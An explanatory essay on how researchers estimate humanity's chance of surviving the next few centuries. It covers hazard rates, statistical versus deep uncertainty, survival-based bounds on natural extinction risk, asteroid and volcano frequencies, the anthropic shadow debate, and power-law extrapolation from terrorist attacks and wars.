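# Estimating humanity's chance of surviving the next few centuries, and the kind of uncertainty involved

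## What is being estimated, and two kinds of uncertainty

Existential risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation. A central task is to estimate how likely such events are, and so what chance humanity has of surviving the next century, or the next three. Physicists, geologists, philosophers and professional forecasters have all made estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 quantified claims from the literature about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war.

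Published estimates of the total risk over one or a few centuries range from well under 1% to 50%. Estimates for a single hazard can differ far more. Beard and colleagues point out that two calculations of the chance that laboratory work on influenza viruses sets off a pandemic differ by a factor of more than ten million, even though they use the same simple model.

The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how dangerous the world is, and partly because they considered different events or periods, or made different assumptions about what humanity will do in the meantime.

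### The event and the human response

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two problems with this definition. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is premature extinction. Second, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without any disaster if our descendants evolved into a different species. Neither problem matters much over a few centuries, so the definition is good enough here.

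Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) lists human extinction alongside three kinds of failure in which people survive: humanity never reaches an advanced level of technology, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in a good form and then ruins its prospects. Greaves gives more concrete examples. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world.

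Since every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as that of extinction. It is also harder to judge, because an existential catastrophe must be permanent. Greaves observes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. An estimate of existential catastrophe "this century" therefore also includes a forecast of whether humanity would recover in the many centuries afterwards.

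A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but need not end it. Researchers often set the share at 10%, but which events count also depends on the details of the definition. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated several such risks. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as one of the researchers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since it estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The tournament also counted any fall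 in the population below 5,000 as extinction, even if the survivors later repopulated the Earth.

The answers depended heavily on the choice of endpoint. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The specialists' 20% is twenty times the superforecasters' 1%, but much of that gap exists because the first figure is for catastrophe and the second is for extinction.

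Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that an estimate can change the risk it measures. If people overestimate a danger, they will probably work harder to prevent it, which makes it smaller. So if a century passes without the catastrophe a forecast warned of, that alone doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or helped people prevent it. Most estimates deal with this by assuming, often implicitly, that people will keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. Beard and colleagues suspect that this "business as usual" assumption usually overstates future risk, because it leaves out new technology and better governance. They acknowledge that it could instead understate the risk if economic development makes global systems more fragile.

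An estimate depends more on the assumption as the horizon lengthens. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a study of long-range planning from the RAND research institute, treats the power of future people to shape their own time through their decisions as a defining feature of the long term. A figure for the next 300 years depends on choices that some ten generations have not yet made.

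It also helps to know what an estimate was for. Rowe and Beard list uses that need very different levels of accuracy. An insurer needs a good estimate of the probability, but a government deciding which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely. Some figures began as placeholders, for instance to help economists decide how heavily to discount the future, and these are easy to misuse once people cite them as measurements of the danger.

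### From a yearly rate to a chance of survival

Estimates for different periods become comparable through the hazard rate, written *h*: the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. Getting through two years means surviving the first and then, having survived it, surviving the second, so the chance is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*). If the rate stays the same every year, the survival probability over *t* years is

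S(*t*) = (1 − *h*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*ht*)

The exponential form on the right is a close approximation when *h* is small. The risk over the whole period is 1 − S(*t*).

If the hazard rate is 0.2% a year, the probability of surviving 100 years is 0.998^100, or about 0.82, so the risk is about 18%. Over 300 years the survival probability is 0.998^300, or about 0.55, and the risk is about 45%. Multiplying 0.2% by 300 would give 60%, which is too high because humanity faces each year's risk only if it has survived the years before. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 350 years, even though a yearly risk of 0.2% looks negligible beside everyday risks.

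Conversely, a risk *R* over *t* years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*t*). For example, a 20% risk over a century corresponds to about 0.22% a year, which gives a risk of about 49% over 300 years if the rate stays constant. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024) uses the formula to convert the tournament's forecasts for 2023 to 2100 into annual ones.

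A constant rate is a strong assumption. It is a reasonable starting point for asteroid impacts, since the coming century is not very different from the last thousand centuries, but it doesn't fit dangers that people create. Nuclear weapons posed no risk in 1900, and future inventions or treaties could raise or lower the yearly rate. If the rate changes, the chance of survival is the product of the separate yearly chances, (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) and so on, so estimating it requires a forecast of the rate in every year. Not knowing *h* is a separate problem, and it also changes how long-run survival is calculated.

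### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

The philosopher Galavotti describes two meanings that "probability" has had since the notion first appeared. One concerns the statistical behaviour of chance processes, and the other concerns how strongly a person believes something. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of similar trials. The probability that a house burns down this year is roughly the fraction of comparable houses that burn down in a year. On the degree-of-belief reading, usually called Bayesian, a person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence in hand, and revises it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in.

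A probability of human extinction can only be a degree of belief. Rowe and Beard point out that human extinction has never occurred, so it has no relative frequency. Waiting would not provide one, because nobody would be left to record the first case. Frequencies of other events, such as eruptions or nuclear near misses, still count as evidence, but someone has to judge how they bear on extinction.

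Some estimates are still better than others. Bostrom has in mind the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. He compares the situation to an empty cave that might be home to a lion. Either the lion lives there or it doesn't, and perhaps no significant chance process is involved, but a person who can't tell should still treat the cave as unsafe. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who offers a degree of belief should give reasons for it, which others can then challenge.

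The prior matters far more here than in most of science, where plentiful data bring people who start from different priors close together. When data are sparse, they may stay almost where they began. Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability that some new technology is lethal and another starts with 20%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the technology is lethal as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the first person's probability rises to about 2% and the second's to about 33%. Both have handled the evidence correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than sixteen.

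### Statistical and deep uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, by the economist Frank Knight (1921), gives the classic account of why some probabilities are better founded than others. Knight sorts probability judgements by their basis. A person can calculate the odds for a fair die from general principles. An insurer has to estimate the chance of a fire by counting past cases in a reasonably uniform class of buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is so nearly unique that no useful group of similar cases exists. He still forms an estimate, and even judges how good it is. Knight reserved "risk" for situations in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases is known, and "uncertainty" for those in which nobody can assemble such a group.

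He did not think the border was sharp, because nothing is absolutely unique and any case can be put in some class if similarity is defined loosely enough. Humanity, for example, belongs to the class of mammal species and also to the class of species that have built nuclear weapons, which has one known member. Someone who wants a frequency for extinction can have one, but it depends largely on the class they choose.

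Knight also conceded that a person facing a single, isolated decision has no practical reason to treat a measurable risk differently from an unmeasurable uncertainty. Someone betting on one draw from an urn of red and black balls, without knowing the proportions, has to act as if the chances were even. This is fair for a single bet, but the distinction still matters when deciding what research to fund or how far to trust a number when new information arrives, because both depend on where the number came from.

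Modern writers on planning have extended Knight's idea. Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the models that describe how the main driving forces are related;
2. the probability distributions to put on the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

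When the question is humanity's survival over centuries, people can disagree about the model, the probabilities and the values. Specialists dispute whether a collapsed civilisation would rebuild itself, which is a question about the model. Those who share a model may still disagree about the yearly chance of a nuclear war. Moral philosophers disagree about how bad premature extinction would be compared with a collapse that leaves people alive in misery, and some disagreement, as Greaves records, is over whether extinction would be bad at all.

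Uncertainty is statistical when people understand a process and can calculate the spread of its outcomes from data. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a scale that runs from statistical uncertainty, through cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, to cases where people are unaware of what they do not know. They also distinguish doubt about a model's structure from doubt about its input values, and point out that a person may have little of one and a great deal of the other.

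As a working test, uncertainty is statistical if more observations of the same process would narrow it. More observations may not help when people disagree about which process they are looking at, because each side will fit them into its own model.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair and nobody has seen the other. The fair coin's next toss is unpredictable, but its long-run share of heads is not. That share will typically differ from one half by about 5 percentage points over 100 tosses, and by about half a point over 10,000. The unseen coin might be fair, weighted, or have heads on both sides. A person with no reason to favour either face will still give heads a probability of one half on the first toss, as with the fair coin, but the probabilities for longer runs differ. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin. For the unseen coin, it depends on which biases one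 assumes are likely, and no observation supports either of the following assumptions over the other. The chance is 1 in 11 if every possible bias is equally likely, and 1 in 2 if the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

Someone who had the unseen coin could toss it a few hundred times and reduce their ignorance to ordinary statistical error. Humanity cannot run repeated trials of its own extinction. It can study smaller disasters, but those observations are informative only to people who already agree on how smaller disasters relate to extinction, and much of the dispute is about that relation.

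Most real questions mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about how often large asteroids strike the Earth is mainly statistical, and better surveys of the sky improve the estimate. Estimating whether the survivors of a very large impact could feed themselves and rebuild requires a model of a society that has never existed. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel regard uncertainty about model structure, and about probabilities on which experts cannot agree, as both more important and harder to handle than the statistical kind. They quote the policy analyst E. S. Quade, who called stochastic uncertainties "among the least of our worries."

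## Geological, astronomical and fossil records

Fossils, craters and volcanic deposits form the longest record of the dangers humanity has faced. Researchers can count past impacts and eruptions in it, so the uncertainty about how often they occur is largely statistical, but it is harder to estimate whether people would survive them.

### How long humans have already survived

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, based on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Early humans lived with every natural hazard, known or unknown, so their survival is evidence about the total risk. Adding up the estimated chance that each known hazard kills everyone might leave out dangers that nobody has discovered.

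If the yearly probability of natural extinction is μ, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is

(1 − μ)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000μ)

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, this chance is about one in a million. It rises to about one in ten at a risk of 1 in 87,000, and to about 82% at a risk of 1 in a million. Statisticians call each of these figures the likelihood of a rate, meaning the probability of the observed facts if that rate were the true one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

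Turning a likelihood into a probability that the rate is high or low also requires a prior, but here the prior matters much less than it usually does in this field. Suppose someone initially gives a 99% probability to a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and 1% to a negligible risk. After accounting for 200,000 years of survival, they should give the higher rate a probability of only about 0.01%.

The limits become tighter if humanity's history starts earlier. A fossil from Morocco may put the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 315,000 years ago. Counting Neanderthals as human could move the start back to the split between the two lineages, and counting the whole genus *Homo* could move it back to about two million years ago. The table gives the results, with the risk per century in brackets.

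| Start of the record | Years survived | Risk is probably below | Risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.12%) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.69%) |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.44%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 a year (0.24%) |
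| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.012%) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07%) |

Over 300 years, the "probably below" limit is about 0.34% for the 200,000-year record and 0.03% for the genus. The actual risk could be much lower than these limits, because humanity's survival fits a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million even better than it fits 1 in 870,000.

Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, uses the same reasoning with different cut-offs in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, he is extremely confident that natural extinction risk is below 0.34% per century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05%. At a risk of 0.34% per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting this long. A risk of 0.05% corresponds to one extinction every 200,000 years.

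People quote the genus figure when they want the lowest limit, but it is also the most open to question. *Homo* has survived for two million years, but every species in it except ours has died out. That history counts as one survival or several extinctions depending on what "humanity" includes, which is Knight's problem of choosing a class of similar cases.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their limits with other evidence. Estimates of the extinction rate for mammals range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest estimate implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000, which is well below the limits based on our species' 200,000-year record but slightly above the limit of 1 in 870,000 based on the record of the genus *Homo*. The typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 years after a correction for missing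 fossils, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. These comparisons suggest that our species did not need exceptional luck to survive for 200,000 years.

These comparisons probably overstate the danger of a sudden natural catastrophe. Species also disappear because they gradually evolve into others or lose out to competitors, and our ancestors probably helped drive some other hominins to extinction. *Homo sapiens* is also more numerous and widespread than most mammals, and eats a wider range of foods.

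Since people live in almost every environment on Earth, perhaps only an event that wipes out species everywhere could kill everyone. Palaeontologists recognise five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, a rate of about 1 in a million per century. Adding 13 smaller ones raises the rate to roughly one every 30 million years, or 1 in 300,000 per century. Both rates are far below the upper limits on extinction risk inferred from how long humans have survived.

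### Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars

Researchers have also estimated how often particular natural disasters occur. The intervals below are from studies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. Dividing a century by each interval gives the chance per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
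| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (vast, long-lasting lava flows) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Even a count of past events can be badly uncertain. One study put the interval between very large volcanic eruptions at 1.1 million years and a later one put it at 17,000, a factor of about 65. If every such eruption killed everyone, the higher frequency would be hard to reconcile with human survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it exceeds their 1 in 14,000 limit, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly below that limit and about five times the 1 in 87,000 limit.

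But humans have already lived through an eruption of this kind. The eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped humanity out, but later evidence suggests it didn't. Climate records from East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. These records could still have missed a brief, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery.

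Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. In The Precipice's *Errata*, he corrects the central estimate for the frequency of Toba-sized eruptions from one in 80,000 years to one in 800,000, but keeps his overall figure because he had worked it out from the correct number. *Summary of The Precipice* attributes most of this risk to the possibility that civilisation collapses for good. Dust and sulphate particles would block sunlight, and the world has only about six months of food in reserve. Ord's estimate depends on the eruption rate and also on a judgement about whether a starving civilisation would recover.

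There is less room for dispute about the risk from exploding stars because the events are so rare. A supernova or gamma-ray burst could strip away much of the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. *Summary of The Precipice* puts the chance of a stellar explosion close enough to destroy 30% of the ozone at about 1 in 5 million per century, and that of a comparable gamma-ray burst at 1 in 2.5 million. These estimates differ somewhat from the figures in the table, but all are tiny.

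The main disagreement about asteroids is over how large an impact would have to be to cause extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* contrasts Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction by asteroid in the next century with a figure of 1 in 300 million from Jean-Marc Salotti. The two figures measure different things. The 1 in 300 million matches the long-run rate per century that Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, estimated for Earth impacts by objects about 100 km across. His estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years is far lower, at 2.2 × 10^−12, or about 1 in 450 billion.

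Salotti set his threshold at 100 km because an asteroid that size would release enough energy to kill everything on the Earth's surface and boil off the top 200 metres of the oceans. He expects that people in some places would survive a 10 km asteroid, roughly the size of the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count asteroids above 5 km as possible threats to human survival when they compare impact rates with their limits. Asteroids of at least 5 km hit about every 6 million years and those of 100 km about every 30 billion, so the choice of threshold changes the relevant rate by a factor of about 5,000. Crater counts can't settle which threshold is right, because that depends on whether some people could find food and shelter through years of darkness.

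Salotti estimated the long-run rate of giant impacts in more than one way. Extrapolating from craters on the Moon gives 0.03 to 0.37 per billion years, depending on whose formula he uses. Extrapolating from the asteroids that now pass near the Earth gives about 0.033. The agreement at the lower end is encouraging, but both methods extend curves from smaller objects to a size for which there are hardly any cases. Most of the Moon's giant impact basins are more than three billion years old, so the rate has clearly not been constant over the life of the solar system.

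Salotti's estimate for the coming century is so much lower because astronomers can look for the asteroids themselves. The current catalogue of near-Earth objects contains no asteroids as large as 100 km, and one would normally take millions of years to drift into a dangerous orbit. Humanity would probably have centuries of warning, which Salotti thinks would be enough time to settle Mars. He therefore treats the extinction risk from giant asteroids as negligible and attributes nearly all the remaining risk to comets from the outer solar system, which might give less than six years' warning.

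He estimates that about 1.5 giant comets have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that the chance of a collision on each return is 2.4 × 10^−9. Multiplying these gives the risk over 100 years:

1.5 × (100 ÷ 165,000) × 2.4 × 10^−9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^−12

Salotti warns that his results could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also assumes that a comet impact would almost certainly lead to human extinction, since survivors would have to live in sealed shelters for decades or longer and maintain everything they depended on.

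### Survivorship bias

People who study human extinction necessarily belong to a species that has not yet gone extinct. Even if most species like ours died young, the few survivors would look back on a long history and might wrongly conclude that they had been safe. This survivorship bias could undermine the whole argument from humanity's past.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to work out how large the effect could be. The anthropic shadow is their name for the histories that nobody can observe because they would have left no observers. Let *P* be the probability that a certain catastrophe struck during some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would have survived it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people are here to ask, is

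*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* and *Q* are both 10%, survivors would find traces of the catastrophe about 1.1% of the time, roughly nine times less often than it actually happens. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is no guide to the frequency of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could have distorted their limits. They assumed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, humans had to pass a further step, such as language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which humans reached that step before dying out.

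In the simplest version, the step happens by chance and is equally likely in every year. The correction is then small, even if the step normally takes far longer than 200,000 years. The limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, the species that take the step usually do so early. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science, the few that developed it would do so after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find a history of roughly that length behind them, not one of 200,000 years.

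The argument fails if science can never arrive early. If science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years, every species that develops it has a 200,000-year record whatever the extinction rate, so the record is uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried intermediate versions, in which the arrival of science becomes likelier over time or requires several stages. In the cases they examined, the bias became severe only when the chance of science arriving within the first 10,000 years was less than one in a trillion.

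They find such rigid timetables implausible because modern human behaviour spread unevenly. Some African communities made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence that the timetable was not fixed, though it doesn't show how early science could have appeared. If humans had survived the Toba eruption by extraordinary luck, other species should show signs of the disaster too, but most of the other great apes did not suffer a population crash around that time.

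In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is necessary. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

As a made-up example, suppose the geological record covers a hundred generations and contains one eruption of a kind that life survives only 10% of the time. We want to know whether the chance of an eruption was 10% or 1% per generation. Survivors should expect to find about one eruption in their past at the higher rate and about 0.1 at the lower rate. If we take survival for granted, finding one therefore favours the higher rate by about four to one. But life would have had only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of lasting a hundred generations at the higher rate, compared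 with about 40% at the lower one, so its survival favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to one. Together, the evidence favours the 1% rate, which is also the frequency in the record, by about 1,250 to one.

The intuition behind the anthropic shadow often comes from an analogy with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch no small fish however many the pond contains, so the catch is no evidence of their number. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has holes that size. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, he thinks people should not ignore what their own existence implies about the rate of catastrophes. Philosophers disagree about how to treat such evidence, and the same issue arises in the doomsday argument, which tries to predict humanity's future from its place in history.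 *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also opposes the correction, although its author claims to be "extremely uncertain".

The outcome of this debate makes little practical difference to the limits on human extinction risk. If Thomas is right, they don't change, and if he is wrong, they change by less than a factor of two unless science had to arrive late.

The problem is harder for events that would end all life on Earth. Life has existed for nearly four billion years, but intelligent observers may need about that long to evolve. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005) that, if so, the Earth's survival alone could not rule out even a very high rate of such disasters. Thomas quotes their example of a universe in which the typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 1,000 years. Any observers would still be in one of the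 rare places that had escaped.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by looking at when the Earth formed instead of how long it has lasted. If some cosmic process destroys whole regions of space at random, fewer regions remain as the universe ages, so most observers should live on planets that formed early. For example, if a region had a life expectancy of one billion years, it would be about 55 times as likely to survive until observers evolved on a planet if that planet had formed four billion years earlier. Astronomers can estimate when habitable planets formed across the universe, and the Earth formed relatively late, which would be surprising if such destruction were common.

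From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion per year, or about 1 in 10 million per century. *Summary of The Precipice* cites the result for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space proves unstable and changes into a different state, destroying everything in its path. The method depends on models of planet formation and works only for catastrophes that would leave no observers in the affected region. It does not apply to a disease or a volcanic winter that killed humans but spared the planet.

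### Old hazards and modern civilisation

Early humans did not depend on power stations, harbours or an international grain trade, so a natural hazard can be more dangerous today even if it is no more frequent than it was 100,000 years ago. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. A storm of the same size would have done almost nothing to hunter-gatherers, but today it could damage electricity networks and satellites across much of the world. Humanity may have lived through hundreds of such storms, but that survival doesn't show how an industrial society would fare.

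New dangers can also combine with old ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, citing the risk researcher Seth Baum, note that a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. They also acknowledge that a disease that once might have killed off an isolated group could now spread around the world by air travel. Its earlier outbreaks may have left no trace that archaeologists could find. Some natural risks have risen in these ways, but others have fallen because people today are far more numerous and widely spread than their ancestors and have medicine, food stores and telescopes.

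Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that their limits still carry some information in these cases. For natural diseases to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using the loosest limit, or 870, using the tightest. And if human activity more than doubles a risk, most of that risk is man-made and no longer counts as natural. This is a fair defence of the figures as limits on purely natural risk, but a government preparing for solar storms or pandemics needs to know the total danger, including the part caused by human activity.

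The reply also covers only extinction. The 200,000-year record provides almost no evidence about the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for about 95% of that time. Applying the same likelihood calculation to 10,000 years of civilisation without a permanent worldwide collapse gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% per century. Counting only the roughly 200 years of industrial society gives a limit of about 68% per century, which rules out almost nothing.

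The limits do not apply to dangers that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the lower end of his range implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk and more than 250 times their tightest. Kennedy's odds were one man's judgement during a crisis, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption made for the example, so neither comes from a long record.

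## Extrapolation from smaller disasters and multi-step models

Humanity has survived natural risks for 200,000 years, which limits estimates of how high those risks are, but modern weapons are too new to have a similar record. No war, terrorist attack or laboratory accident has caused human extinction, so researchers who want to estimate its probability have to start from smaller disasters. Some fit a curve to the sizes of past disasters and extend it to larger ones. Others break extinction into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances.

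Extending a curve from smaller disasters assumes that the largest ones follow the same pattern, while multiplying the probabilities of steps assumes that the analyst has found the right steps.

### Terrorist attacks and the power law

The sizes of disasters do not cluster around an average the way adult heights do. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) illustrates the difference with the heights of Americans. If these followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

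In a power law, the probability that an event has a size of at least *x* is

Pr(X ≥ *x*) = (*x* ÷ *x*_min)^−(α − 1)

where *x*_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds and the exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by 10^(α − 1), however large the event already is. If α is 2, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 2.4, they are 25 times as rare. Some researchers quote α − 1 instead, but all the exponents below are values of α.

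In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. About 8% of the attacks killed at least ten people, and a power law with an exponent of 2.4 fitted the death tolls of these attacks well.

They tested whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people, was a statistical outlier. They removed it from the data, where the next largest attack had killed about 500 people, and calculated the chance that at least one attack as deadly as the one on 11 September would have happened during the period. To allow for sampling error, they refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data. They also tried two other curves with long tails, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, because statistical tests did not show which of the three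 was right.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, *x*_min fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, *x*_min estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about three, and the attack was not extremely unlikely on any of the curves. But it was less than six times as large as the second-largest attack in the data, while an attack that killed eight billion people would be 16 million times as large as that one.

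The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the power law that far to show why nobody should trust the result. The answer was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years. The same figure follows from Clauset and Woodard's fit if there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the 2007 level, and so 100,000 over the period:

0.083 × (8 billion ÷ 10)^−1.4 × 100,000 ≈ 3 × 10^−9

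The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and reaching the whole of humanity takes about seven more. Over that distance, a small change in the exponent has a huge effect. Suppose two curves agree at 1,000 deaths, but above that size one has an exponent of 1.5 and the other has an exponent of 2. At 10 billion deaths, their probabilities differ by a factor of

10^(7 × 0.5) ≈ 3,200

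Published exponents do differ by about this much. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier analysis of attacks between 1968 and 2004, found an exponent close to 2. The gap between 2 and 2.4 changes the probability about 600-fold over seven orders of magnitude. According to titotal, the exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years the data cover. The curve might not be a power law at all. A very slight downward bend would be hard to see in the data but could make the extrapolated probability at least 1,000 times lower.

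Avoiding long-tailed curves altogether would be worse. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch warned in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) that models with thin tails, in which very large events are practically impossible, would badly underestimate future deaths from terrorism.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates extinction risk from biological attacks with a power law. It takes an exponent of 1.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and assumes one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie guess that one in ten such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 0.04% over 300 years.

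Clauset and Woodard's fit to data on terrorism as a whole, again assuming 2,000 attacks a year, implies a yearly chance of only about 1 in 9 billion that any attack kills more than five billion people. The figure for biological attacks alone is more than 100,000 times higher. Since the overall figure should already include biological attacks, at least one of the extrapolations must be badly wrong.

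### Wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random at a constant rate. Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that both claims fitted the data. A new war began every 1.9 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.53, which means that wars become rarer with size much more slowly than terrorist attacks do. The model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, in which 16.6 million people died in battle.

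If the curve continued to eight billion battle deaths, the chance of such a war would be about 1.7% per century, or 5% over 300 years. This is not a sensible forecast, since most people are not soldiers and the curve does not describe how a war would kill everyone else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar calculation for biological warfare. They used an exponent of 1.41 and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of wars that killed more than five billion people, and that a tenth of those wars would lead to extinction. This gave a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. They started the curve at a single death. Starting it at 1,000 deaths, the minimum for a war in Clauset's data, would have made their estimate about 17 times higher.

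Any such forecast also assumes that the danger of war stays the same. The record is too short to show whether that danger fell after 1945, as many people believe. Clauset counted 19 large wars, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths, between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. When he simulated histories in which the underlying danger never changed, about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The calm would have to last roughly another 100 years to be clear evidence of a lasting change. A forecast for the next three centuries therefore has to assume whether efforts to prevent large wars have worked, because the data cannot show it.

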